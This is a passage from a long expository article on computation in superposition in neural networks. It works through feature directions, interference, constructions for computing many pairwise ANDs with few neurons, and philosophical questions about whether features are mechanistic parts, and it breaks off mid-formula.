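# Computation in superposition: do neural networks unpack features before computing with them?

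## What does it mean to compute with superposed features?

Computation in superposition is a way for a layer of an artificial neural network to compute a larger number of nonlinear functions of its input than it has units for computing them. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out. It extends the older idea of superposition (unrelated to quantum mechanics), which is that a layer can store more separate pieces of information than it has dimensions if only a few are present at any one time. Several groups have proved that networks can compute in this way, and some small trained networks do something like it. How much large networks do so is unsettled. Whether the separate pieces of information are working parts of such a network or only an observer's convenient description of it is a more philosophical question, and is also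 unsettled.

### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then puts the total through a nonlinear function. Most of the theory uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For a whole layer,

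a′ = ReLU(Wa + b),

where a is the incoming list, W holds the weights, b holds the biases and a′ is the list of outputs. These outputs are the layer's activations. A layer with d neurons has d activations, which together form a vector in a d-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well, and nothing in that process obliges the resulting numbers to make sense to a person.

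A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. It would be convenient if each neuron responded to exactly one feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that some neurons in image models do behave like this, for instance neurons that detect curves, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. They treat features as directions instead. When a feature is present, it adds a particular vector, its feature direction, to the layer's activations. When several features are present, their vectors add up. For features that are simply true or false, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write this as

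a(x) = Σₖ φₖ fₖ(x),

where fₖ(x) is 1 if input x has feature k and 0 if it does not, and φₖ is the direction of feature k. The formula is linear in the features. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, since no weighted sum of the letters in a text will tell you whether it mentions a dog.

Another weighted sum, called a read-off, recovers the value of one feature from the activations. Hänni and colleagues count a feature as properly represented if some read-off vector rₖ satisfies |rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every admissible input x, where ε is a small tolerance. If all the feature directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, each direction can serve as its own read-off vector with zero error. But a d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles, so a layer that carries more than d features must let some of their directions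 overlap, which is called superposition.

The definition of a feature is less clear than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any, though they wrote with one in mind. Roughly, it says that a feature is a property that a large enough network would represent with a dedicated neuron. On that definition, whether a small network has a given feature depends on what a hypothetical larger network would do.

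### Interference

The smallest interesting example of overlapping directions has three features in a plane. Their directions are unit vectors 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. Reading each feature along its own direction gives the following values.

| Active features | Activations | Read-offs for features 1, 2, 3 | Read-offs after a ReLU |
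|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each active feature adds −0.5 to the read-off of every other feature, an error called interference. When one feature is active, the interference does no harm because it is negative and a ReLU removes it. When two are active, each of their read-offs drops to half its proper value, but the two can still be identified. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, point out that no decoding method could distinguish an input with all three features from an empty one.

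How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, and all three on one in a million. The obvious alternative in two dimensions is to give two features an axis each and drop the third, but then the network gets the third feature wrong on 1 input in 100. Sharing is the better choice here. If each feature were active half the time, all three would coincide on one input in eight, and sharing would be a much worse choice. Features are called sparse when only a few of the many are active on any one input, and all work on superposition assumes this sparsity. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained to pass sparse features through a narrow layer arrange them in triangles like this one without being designed to, and also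 in pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

Superposition relies on nonlinearity as well as sparsity. Shi and colleagues show this with an even smaller case, two features in a single dimension, where the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder ReLU(h) returns feature 1 and ReLU(−h) returns feature 2, and both are correct unless both features are active. If each is active with probability p, the total squared error is 2p², against p for storing one feature and treating the other as always absent, so sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. Without the ReLU, no linear read-off can account for more than half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features become, because it is disturbed whenever the other feature is active. With the ReLU, errors occur only on the much rarer inputs where both are active.

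In layers of realistic size, the overlaps can be far smaller than 0.5, which makes even plain linear read-offs usable. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.03, positively or negatively, and the number of directions that can keep all their overlaps below a fixed small value grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten other features are active, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error in a read-off is about √(10/1,000) = 0.1, which is tolerable when the signal is 1. With 5,000 other features active, the typical error would be about 2.2, too large for the read-off to be useful.

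### Neurons that respond to several things

Superposition first attracted attention as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input. It does produce such neurons, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition.

What a neuron responds to is poor evidence of superposition. If two features start on one neuron each and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so each feature can be read off without interference from the other, and the two dimensions still hold only two features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than by the neurons. The directions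 must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. They also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, can arise by accident even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. This occurs when the random starting weights place several features on the same neuron and training leaves them there.

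The rotation is harmless only if the layer just stores features. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the axes of the space differently from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Rotating features before a ReLU therefore changes its output, which is one reason why a theory of how features are stored doesn't automatically explain how they are computed.

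### Storing and computing

In the main experiment of Elhage and colleagues, a network multiplies a long list x of feature values by a matrix W to get a shorter list Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Success means that what comes out is what went in. Hänni and colleagues call this representational superposition: overlapping directions serve to get information through a bottleneck. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, make the same complaint about it, which is that it shows how to compress variables and read them out again, and does not show how to calculate with them while they are compressed. (Elhage and colleagues did also train a small network to compute absolute values with shared neurons, so the complaint applies to the main experiment more than to the whole paper.)

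Computing means producing something that no read-off could already have extracted. For example, the AND of two true-or-false features is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c equals it. The sum would have to be 0 when neither feature is present, so c = 0. It would also have to be 0 when only the first is present, so w₁ = 0, and likewise w₂ = 0. But then the sum is 0 when both are present, where the AND is 1. The AND therefore needs a nonlinear step, which one neuron can supply, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals the AND in all four cases. The straightforward way to compute many such functions is to give each its own neuron. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so computing every pairwise AND, a task called universal AND, would take 4,950 neurons. Computation in superposition would mean computing them all with fewer neurons.

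The neuron above had inputs without interference. It fails on the read-offs from the three-way arrangement in the plane. When features 1 and 2 are both present, interference reduces each read-off to 0.5, and ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) is zero. Doubling the weights fixes this for inputs with at most two features. The new neuron computes ReLU(2r₁ + 2r₂ − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the two read-offs, and returns 1 when features 1 and 2 are present and 0 for every other combination of up to two features. It wrongly returns 0 when all three are present. Since each read-off is a weighted sum of the activations, the expression simplifies to a single ordinary neuron with weights (1, 1.73) and bias −1. Its output depends only on the position of the activations along the line pointing directly away from feature 3. The neuron gives the AND of features 1 and 2 on all sufficiently sparse inputs without calculating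 the value of either feature separately, so it is open to argument whether it "reads off two features and combines them".

### Rival definitions

Three neurons of this kind, one for each pair, would compute all three ANDs from a two-dimensional input. Whether that counts as computation in superposition depends on whose definition one uses. The inputs overlap, but each function has its own neuron, so the network saves no neurons.

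Theorists expect computation in superposition to save resources of some kind, but they disagree about which parts of the computation must be superposed. The first formal treatment was a set of working notes by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, objected that the notes superposed only the neurons and represented every input and output separately. They require inputs, neurons and outputs all to be superposed, with fewer neurons than input features. They argue that a middle layer in a real network receives compressed features and has to pass compressed features on. They also prove a minimum number of neurons for their version of the problem. The method in the earlier notes uses fewer, which they say is because it solves an easier problem. Shi and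 colleagues add that the minimum applies to an architecture that can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs in any order, whereas the earlier task fixes the list in advance.

Hänni and colleagues, who expanded the notes into a paper, use the term for both situations. One of their theorems takes ordinary inputs, with one dimension for each feature, and another takes inputs that are themselves in superposition. They describe the outputs as represented "natively in superposition", meaning that the values of many functions lie across the same neurons and getting any of them out requires a read-off. Part of the disagreement over outputs seems to me to be about whether the layer ends at the neurons, where the outputs are superposed, or after the read-offs, where they are separate.

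Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) set a stricter requirement in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. They say a network computes in superposition only if it stores its features in superposition, performs more computations on those features than it has neurons, and does so over several consecutive layers. They require several layers because a designer who can choose how the inputs enter the network can arrange them so that the first step of every computation is exact, with no interference, and training can find the same arrangement. This doesn't work from the second layer onward, because each layer must use the previous layer's output, including its errors. A result about a single layer might therefore be weak evidence about deep networks.

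Papers also differ in what they count as computation. Adler and Shavit include a task in which the network only reorders its input features. Reordering is linear, so a definition that counts nonlinear functions would exclude it, although doing it within overlapping directions still takes resources. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reserves "computation in superposition" for working with features that arrive already superposed, and uses "compressed computation" for coping with a shortage of nonlinear units. By that standard, the three AND neurons in the plane are an example of computation in superposition but not of compressed computation.

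In most of this work, a layer computes more nonlinear functions of sparse features than it has nonlinear units. The term "computation in superposition" is most useful in this sense because it picks out the surprising claim. This definition leaves open how the inputs and outputs are represented and how many layers are involved, and a result proved for one combination need not hold for another.

### Mechanisms, parts and operations

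If a layer computes thousands of functions with a few hundred neurons, we can write down a direction for each feature and a way to read off each function, but this doesn't show that the features do anything in the network. Adler and Shavit assume that they do, and describe features as "fundamental computational units of neural networks". Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks are in a sense "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which every feature would have its own neuron. Even then, a feature could be part of the simulated network without being part of the trained one.

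Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for disputes like this one, developed largely from cases in biology. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, calls a model mechanistic if it identifies components of a system and makes each responsible for a specific task. Such a component is a part, and its contribution to the system's behaviour is its operation. Bechtel's example is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A spindle turns with the flywheel, and hinged arms on the spindle swing outward as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve and closes it as they rise, which slows the engine. The arms are a part, and their operation is to turn speed into an angle that the linkage can use. A computer program could also control the engine by measuring its speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction. Bechtel argues that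 both systems have parts with operations, but that the operations of the arms and the valve do not match the steps of the program. An analysis of a task made in advance, such as "compute the AND of features 1 and 2", can therefore be sensible and still be wrong about how the machine works.

Scientists usually look for mechanisms with two strategies that Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, call decomposition and localization. Decomposition means working out which smaller tasks add up to the behaviour of the whole, and localization means finding the components that perform them. Both are rules of thumb that assume, sometimes wrongly, that the system has separate components for these tasks.

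Bechtel describes a path that research often follows, in which each stage corrects the one before. It tends to start with simple localization, which credits a whole activity to a single component. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area in the frontal cortex. Complex localization divides the activity into several tasks and gives each to a different component, usually with the work passing in one direction. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas of the brain. Researchers then tend to discover feedback and arrive at a model of an integrated system, in which the components constantly modify one another's activity. Bechtel's example is the macaque visual system, for which Felleman and van Essen listed 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible.

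The components of an integrated system, as Bechtel uses the phrase, keep their own tasks. In the macaque's visual system, for example, some regions still process colour, others shape and others movement. In the stronger sense that matters for superposition, a system is integrated if its behaviour depends so heavily on how the whole is organised that one cannot assign tasks to separate parts at all. Bechtel doubts that the brain is integrated in this sense and regards the claim that it is as excessive holism. Unlike the brain, a ReLU layer passes activity through once, in one direction, so feedback cannot integrate it. If a superposed layer is integrated, it must be because so many functions share the same neurons.

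Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, offers a way to treat the difference as a matter of degree. He imagines a building that is perfectly insulated from the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable, because the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes. Simon notes that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but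 that such systems are common in nature.

A superposed layer resembles Simon's building if we tabulate how strongly each read-off responds to each feature. The numbers are large where a read-off responds to its own feature and small elsewhere, so the features look like well-insulated rooms. A table of neurons against features doesn't show this resemblance, because each neuron may serve many features, while each cubicle belongs to only one room. The first table also records only what an observer's read-offs would pick up. To show that a feature is a part of the network, we need facts about what acts on what inside it, just as Simon's coefficients record how fast heat flows from one cubicle to another.

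Two questions follow. The first is whether a layer unpacks its features, restoring a separate value for each one before computing with it, or computes directly on the overlapping activations. The neuron with weights (1, 1.73) can be described either way, so the answer depends partly on what counts as unpacking. The second is whether individual features are parts of the network's mechanism, with their own operations, or whether the computation is so integrated that no operation belongs to any one feature.

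## How can one layer compute more ANDs than it has neurons?

The clearest demonstration that a layer can compute more ANDs than it has neurons is a construction by Hänni and colleagues for universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of features. They choose the layer's weights at random by a simple recipe, without training, and prove that on sparse inputs a weighted sum of the layer's activations gives the AND of any chosen pair with a small error. Each neuron helps compute the ANDs of thousands of pairs, and most of the proof shows that the pairs rarely interfere with one another.

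### Letting pairs share neurons

The obvious design gives each pair of features its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so this layer has 499,500 neurons. When few features are active, nearly all of these neurons output zero. For example, an input with three active features activates only three neurons, one for each pair.

The shared design uses the same kind of neuron but connects it to many features. Each neuron connects to each feature independently with probability p. Each connection has weight 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1. If n of a neuron's features are active, its output is ReLU(n − 1), which is 0 when n is 0 or 1, and 1 when n is 2. The neuron therefore switches on when any two or more of its features are active.

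We learn little from one such neuron because it responds the same way to every pair of features it connects to, so we use a group of neurons. The neurons that connect to a feature form that feature's codeword, and the neurons that two features' codewords share form the codeword for the AND of those features. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, we average the activations of all the neurons that connect to both. This read-off is a weighted sum that gives each of those neurons equal weight and all other neurons zero.

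With 1,000 features, 600 neurons and a probability p = 0.1 that a given feature connects to a given neuron, each neuron connects to about 100 features and so receives both features of about 5,000 pairs. Each feature connects to about 60 neurons, and two features share about 600 × 0.1² = 6 neurons, even though the layer has only one neuron for every 832 pairs.

### The error in each case

The error in a read-off depends on whether the pair's features are on and on how many other features are active.

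If both features are on, every neuron in the codeword is connected to at least two active features. Its output is 1 plus the number of other active features connected to it. Each feature connects to a given neuron with probability 0.1, so the average output over the codeword is 1 plus about 0.1 for each other active feature.

If only one of the two features is on, it cancels the bias of −1, leaving the neuron at zero. Each other active feature connected to the neuron then adds 1. The read-off should be 0, but it averages about 0.1 for each other active feature.

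If both are off, a neuron in the codeword switches on only when it connects to at least two of the other active features. It connects to any particular two with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so this error is much smaller as long as few features are active. The average read-offs in the example are as follows.

| Active features in total | Both on (should be 1) | One on (should be 0) | Both off (should be 0) |
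|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Every error makes the value computed for an AND too high, because neither the weights nor the outputs can be negative. With ten active features, a false AND with one of its features on gets a value of 0.9, almost the value a true AND should get. Subtracting a constant would help if every input had the same number of active features, but that number usually varies.

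### Why the proof needs logarithms

Some pairs do much worse than the averages in the table because they share fewer than six neurons. The probability that two features share none is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024. Across 499,500 pairs, that leaves about 1,200 with no codeword, so their ANDs can't be read this way. About 7,300 more pairs share only one neuron, so one unlucky connection makes the read-off wrong by a full unit. When just two features are active, exactly one AND is true, but on average about 600 of the false ones read 0.5 or more, mostly for pairs that share only one or two neurons.

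Connecting the neurons more densely doesn't solve the problem. With p = 0.2, two features share 24 neurons on average and almost every pair has a codeword, but each further active feature adds 0.2 to the false readings instead of 0.1.

Adding neurons helps. With d neurons, the chance that a pair shares none, which leaves its codeword empty, is about e^(−dp²). Since m features form about m²/2 pairs, dp² must exceed roughly 2 ln m to make even one empty codeword unlikely. The number of neurons that a typical pair shares, dp², must therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of features. In the example, the expected number of empty codewords drops to one at about 1,300 neurons. At 3,000 neurons, which is still only one neuron for every 166 pairs, the expected number of false ANDs with a readout of 0.5 or more on a two-feature input falls below 0.01.

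At a fixed p, however, extra neurons only reduce the scatter around the averages in the table and don't change the averages themselves. If s features are active, the average error is about sp, so keeping it below a tolerance ε requires p to be below about ε/s. Two features share dp² neurons, so d has to grow as 1/p² to keep this number from shrinking. Together, these requirements give a width of about (s²/ε²) log m, before the further logarithms that a full proof adds. Because the width depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, a layer can compute the ANDs of many pairs with few neurons.

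Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, which makes a typical pair share log⁴m neurons. If at least one feature of the pair is on, they bound the error by a multiple of s² log²m/√d. If both are off, the bound is a multiple of s³ log⁴m/d. These bounds are crude because they allow for an error of about s in every disturbed neuron. They then use a looser bound of order log⁴m/√d on the total error and conclude that a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough when s is fixed and m is large. For any given input, a random choice of weights fails with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of m. There are fewer than mˢ inputs with s active features, so at least one choice of weights must work for all of them.

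The theorem describes how the width grows, but it isn't a practical guide to how wide a layer should be. As Shi and colleagues point out, log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features if the logarithm is to base 2. That is still less than the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs that a million features form, but at ε = 0.1 the factor 1/ε² multiplies it by 100, which makes it larger than the number of pairs. The small example suggests that far fewer neurons are enough if occasional errors are acceptable.

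### What counts as readable

The theorem guarantees that the ANDs are ε-linearly represented, the same standard Hänni and colleagues set for stored features. This means each AND has a read-off, possibly with a constant added, that is within ε of the correct value on every admissible input.

If a layer's output is within less than 1/4 of the AND on every input, some nonlinear computation must have happened, because a weighted sum of the features can't get that close. The best a weighted sum can do is an error of 1/4. For example, (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when none, one or both of the features are on, so it is always 1/4 away from their AND. No weighted sum does better because, for any weighted sum, the value with both features on plus the value with neither on equals the total of the two values with one on. For the AND, these totals are 1 and 0. The errors on the four inputs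 must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

The half-million read-offs are weighted sums, so they cannot supply the nonlinear step needed to compute an AND. They only select which neurons to average. A network also does not have to calculate every read-off. *Compressed Computation* treats its read-offs as a stand-in for later layers that would use some of the ANDs.

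A more common standard is linear separability, which requires some weighted sum of the activations to be higher on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. The difference can be arbitrarily small, which causes problems when a later layer has to combine features. By contrast, if two features are ε-linearly represented with read-off vectors r₁ and r₂, the neuron ReLU(r₁ · a + r₂ · a − 1) computes their AND with an error below 2ε, because the two errors at most add and a ReLU never increases an error.

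This guarantee does not hold for features that are only separable. Hänni and colleagues consider activations (u, v) where u and v can each take any value between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is present when u is positive, and feature 2 when v is positive. Two inputs can then have almost identical activations but differ in a feature. A ReLU layer with fixed weights can magnify a difference only by a limited factor, so it cannot give a read-off near 1 for one of these inputs and near 0 for the other. The AND of the two features therefore cannot be ε-linearly represented for any useful ε.

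Three neurons can make the AND in this example linearly separable, contrary to their stronger claim that no layer can. If the neurons compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u) and ReLU(u − v), the first minus the other two equals the smaller of u and v, which is positive exactly when both features are present. But inputs where the AND is true can still be arbitrarily close to inputs where it is false, so the slightest interference can reverse the answer. Their reason for preferring ε-linear representation therefore still holds, since a layer that receives superposed features always receives some interference.

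Linear read-offs need more dimensions if they must be accurate on every input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if weighted sums must recover the features for every possible set of k active ones, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as k². With nonlinear decoding, it only has to grow in proportion to k, up to logarithms. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that about k log m dimensions are enough for linear read-offs that only have to work with high probability on a given set of active features. For a typical set, the interference from different features partly cancels, so the total grows as √k. In the worst case, all the features shift a read-off in the same direction, and the total grows as k. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*,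 found the same gap when they read ANDs from superposed features. The theorem on universal AND holds the number of active features fixed, so its constants hide this dependence on k.

### Inputs that are already superposed

So far every feature has had an input of its own. In the middle of a network, the features would instead arrive as overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by replacing each connection with a read-off. A neuron that used to add up features 3, 17 and 40 now takes the dot product of the incoming activations with φ₃ + φ₁₇ + φ₄₀, the sum of their directions. In matrix form, if W holds the old connections, R the read-offs, Φ the feature directions and b the list of true-or-false values, the new layer computes

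ReLU(WRΦb − 1) ≈ ReLU(Wb − 1),

because RΦ is close to the identity matrix. W and R multiply out to a single weight matrix, so this is still an ordinary layer.

Each neuron now adds up many slightly inaccurate feature readings. Suppose the example's 1,000 features lie along random directions in 600 dimensions. Two directions typically overlap by about 0.04. A neuron that connects to 100 features picks up 100 such errors from every active feature, which typically total √(100/600) ≈ 0.41. Three active features together add an error of about 0.7 to a sum in which a difference of 1 separates on from off, so a layer that worked tolerably with separate inputs would work badly here.

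To keep this error small, the number of features per neuron, pm, must stay well below d. Since p is about 1/√d up to logarithms, m must stay below about d^(3/2), so d must be at least about m^(2/3), the width given in the paper's abstract. In the paper's single-layer theorem, however, a width of about √m/ε² is enough, and a corollary allows m to be any fixed power of d. For one layer, √m is the figure to use, as Shi and colleagues do in their comparison of published bounds. However, the proof sketch omits the error calculation, and the estimate above suggests that random directions and simple averaging would need m^(2/3). The theorem guarantees only that some encoding and some weights achieve √m. The power 2/3 also appears in the paper's result for many layers, which relies on error-correcting layers between the computing ones.

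The number of dimensions needed to store the inputs together can be considered separately from the number of neurons. Li and colleagues give every pair of the m features its own unit, so they save no neurons, but all the units read the same superposed vector. Each unit adds its readings of the two features, which would total 0, 1 or 2 without interference, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. They calculate how many dimensions the shared vector needs for all m²/2 units to be right at once with high probability. When the number of active features, k, is small enough compared with m, the vector needs about 8k log m dimensions with a threshold of 3/2, but only 2k log m with the best threshold.

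The best threshold is above the halfway point. Inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so the largest random interference tends to come from them and push sums upward. In simulations with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, a threshold adjusted this way got every AND right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with 2 trials for a threshold of 3/2 at the same width.

The errors also come in clusters. If an inactive feature has a large read-off, its ANDs with many active features are wrong on the same input. Driving the expected number of errors to zero therefore takes twice as many dimensions in this setting as making it unlikely that any error occurs. In both cases the width grows only with log m, while the number of units grows as m², so storing the inputs in superposition takes relatively few dimensions. The layer saves neurons because the ANDs share them.

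### ANDs of more than two features

The same design computes ANDs of three features if the bias is −2 instead of −1, so that a neuron switches on only when at least three of its features are active. For ANDs of n features, the bias is −(n − 1) and the read-off averages the neurons that connect to all n features.

Neurons connected to all three features of a triple are rarer than those connected to a pair, so the connections have to be denser. With a connection probability of p = 0.1, three features share only 0.6 of the 600 neurons on average, and more than half of all triples share none. Raising the average to six, the figure for pairs, requires p ≈ 0.22. All but about 400,000 of the roughly 166 million triples of 1,000 features would then be readable to some extent. But if two features of a triple are on and the third is off, each further active feature now adds 0.22 to the false reading.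 For ANDs of n features in a layer of width d, Hänni and colleagues let p shrink only as d^(−1/n), up to logarithmic factors, so interference falls more slowly with width when n is larger.

Any true-or-false function of a few features can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs of various sizes. Exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two features is present, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). The majority of three features is the sum of their three pairwise ANDs minus twice the AND of all three. Errors add up in these sums, and exclusive or doubles the error of its AND. The single features must also remain available, because every neuron with a bias of −1 outputs zero when only one feature is active.

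With this method, one layer can represent any sparse circuit of logic gates that is a few steps deep. A circuit with L steps of two-input gates can depend on up to 2ᴸ features, so the layer needs a separate block of neurons for each size of AND, from 2 to 2ᴸ inputs. The width grows exponentially with the number of steps, so several layers are a better choice for deep circuits.

### Random layers

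Hänni and colleagues also prove that every pairwise AND can be read from a layer whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and whose biases are all zero. The layer therefore doesn't need to be designed or trained for the task, and only the read-offs depend on which AND we want. For a fixed number of active features, the width it needs is again about 1/ε², up to powers of log m.

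We can read the AND of features 1 and 2 by adding up the activations of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, subtracting the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescaling the result. If feature 2 is off, its weights don't affect the activations, so sorting the neurons by the sign of those weights splits them at random and the two groups cancel on average. The same is true if feature 1 is off. If both are on, the two weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the others, so the total inputs to the same-sign neurons are more spread out. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so the group with the larger spread has the larger average activation.

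When both features are on, no others are active, and the weights have standard deviation 1, the same-sign neurons average about 0.80 and the opposite-sign neurons about 0.33. When only one of the two features is on, both groups average 0.40. Without the ReLU, both groups would average zero in every case, so the read-off would contain no information about the AND.

Other active features blur the difference between the groups and add noise, so the typical error is roughly proportional to s/√d. With 600 random neurons and two active features, the readout for a false AND is typically within about 0.17 of zero. Every pair can be read because each has about 300 neurons in each group. But pairs with both features off are just as noisy as pairs with one on, whereas in the sparse design they have nearly no noise.

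*Compressed Computation* makes a similar comparison using approximate variances. The variance of a read-off is about s/(√d log²m) in the sparse construction and about s²/d in a dense layer where every neuron contributes to every AND. The dense layer has noisier neurons but averages over many more of them. It is more accurate when s is below about √d/log²m. Networks trained on universal AND also learn dense weights, and freezing their first layer at random values gives similar read-offs.

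The random-layer theorem extends to superposed inputs if all the input vectors have nearly the same length. If they don't, two extra layers can bring them to a common length. This version allows the number of features to be any fixed power of the width.

The theorem also weakens the conclusions one can draw from a readable AND. Designed and random layers both pass the test of ε-linear representation. Passing it shows that a nonlinear layer has mixed sparse features in enough different ways for a weighted sum to pick out their combinations, but not that training created the function or that any later layer uses it.

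## Are the features unpacked before the layer computes on them?

A layer that receives superposed features could recover a separate value for each one and then compute with those values. Adler and Shavit (2024; revised version presented at ICLR 2026) use this kind of unpacking to derive a layer's weights, but the running network doesn't do it. Their derivation multiplies the incoming activations by a "decompression" matrix with one row for each feature. They merge this matrix with another one before the network runs, so the network never holds a separate number for each feature.

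### Compression and decompression

The derivation starts with a list y with one entry for each of m features, 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. A compression matrix C turns this list into the activations of n neurons, x = Cy. Each column of C is one feature's codeword, with a 1 for every neuron that stands for the feature and a 0 elsewhere. Adler and Shavit choose the codewords at random and let their length grow with log m.

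The decompression matrix D estimates the m features in y from the neuron activations x. Each row of D averages the activations of the neurons in one feature's codeword. Since x = Cy, the estimates are Dx = DCy, which is close to y if DC is close to the identity matrix. The entry of DC in row i and column j is the fraction of feature i's codeword that also belongs to feature j's codeword. This fraction is 1 on the diagonal and small elsewhere, because two random codewords usually share few neurons.

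Suppose a million features share 100,000 neurons and each codeword has 20 neurons. About one pair of codewords in 250 shares a neuron, and the corresponding entry of DC is then usually 1/20. When a single feature is active, its own read-off is 1, about 4,000 others are 1/20, and the rest are 0. Rounding every read-off to 0 or 1 would recover y exactly.

### Rearranging features with one small matrix

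The simplest task in the paper is to rearrange the features, for example so that feature 1 takes the place of feature 6. A permutation matrix P does this to the full list y. To do it to the compressed activations, we can decompress with D, rearrange with P and compress again with C. These steps combine into a single matrix, CPD, which is only n × n.

A case small enough to check by hand has six features in four neurons. Each codeword is a different pair of neurons.

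| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

Suppose only one feature is active at a time, and the layer has to swap features 1 and 6 and leave the other four unchanged. If feature 1 is active, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). D turns them into six estimates, (1, ½, ½, ½, ½, 0). P swaps the first and last estimates, which gives (0, ½, ½, ½, ½, 1). For each neuron, C then adds up the estimates of the three features whose codewords include it, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Adding a bias of −1 and applying a ReLU gives (0, 0, 1, 1), the codeword of feature 6. The same steps give the right answer for the other five features.

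The designer can carry out the three multiplications beforehand. CPD comes to a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Applied to (1, 1, 0, 0), it gives (1, 1, 2, 2) in one step. The running layer has four inputs and four outputs, and the list of six estimates never exists in it. (With so few neurons the recipe works for only 48 of the 720 possible rearrangements, because many of the codewords have half their neurons in common.)

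In the larger example, CPD writes the active feature's new codeword at full strength and the 4,000 misread features at 0.05 each. Together, the misread features add about 0.04 to the average neuron, but by chance about 20 of the 100,000 neurons receive more than ¼. Adler and Shavit prove that a width of order √m log m can keep this error below ¼ on every neuron when at most two features are active. This width is close to the minimum they establish for such tasks.

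Two more ReLU layers then clean the codeword by setting activations of ¼ or less to 0 and activations of ¾ or more to 1. For each neuron with activation x, they compute u = ReLU(x − ¼) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2u).

### An AND layer, step by step

Unlike a rearrangement, an AND is nonlinear, so it is a better test of whether a layer unpacks its features before computing. The simplest AND layer in the paper handles a list in which each input occurs only once, such as 3 AND 6, 2 AND 4, and 7 AND 9. It computes

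x₁ = ReLU(C₁D₁ ReLU(C₀D₀x₀ − 1)),

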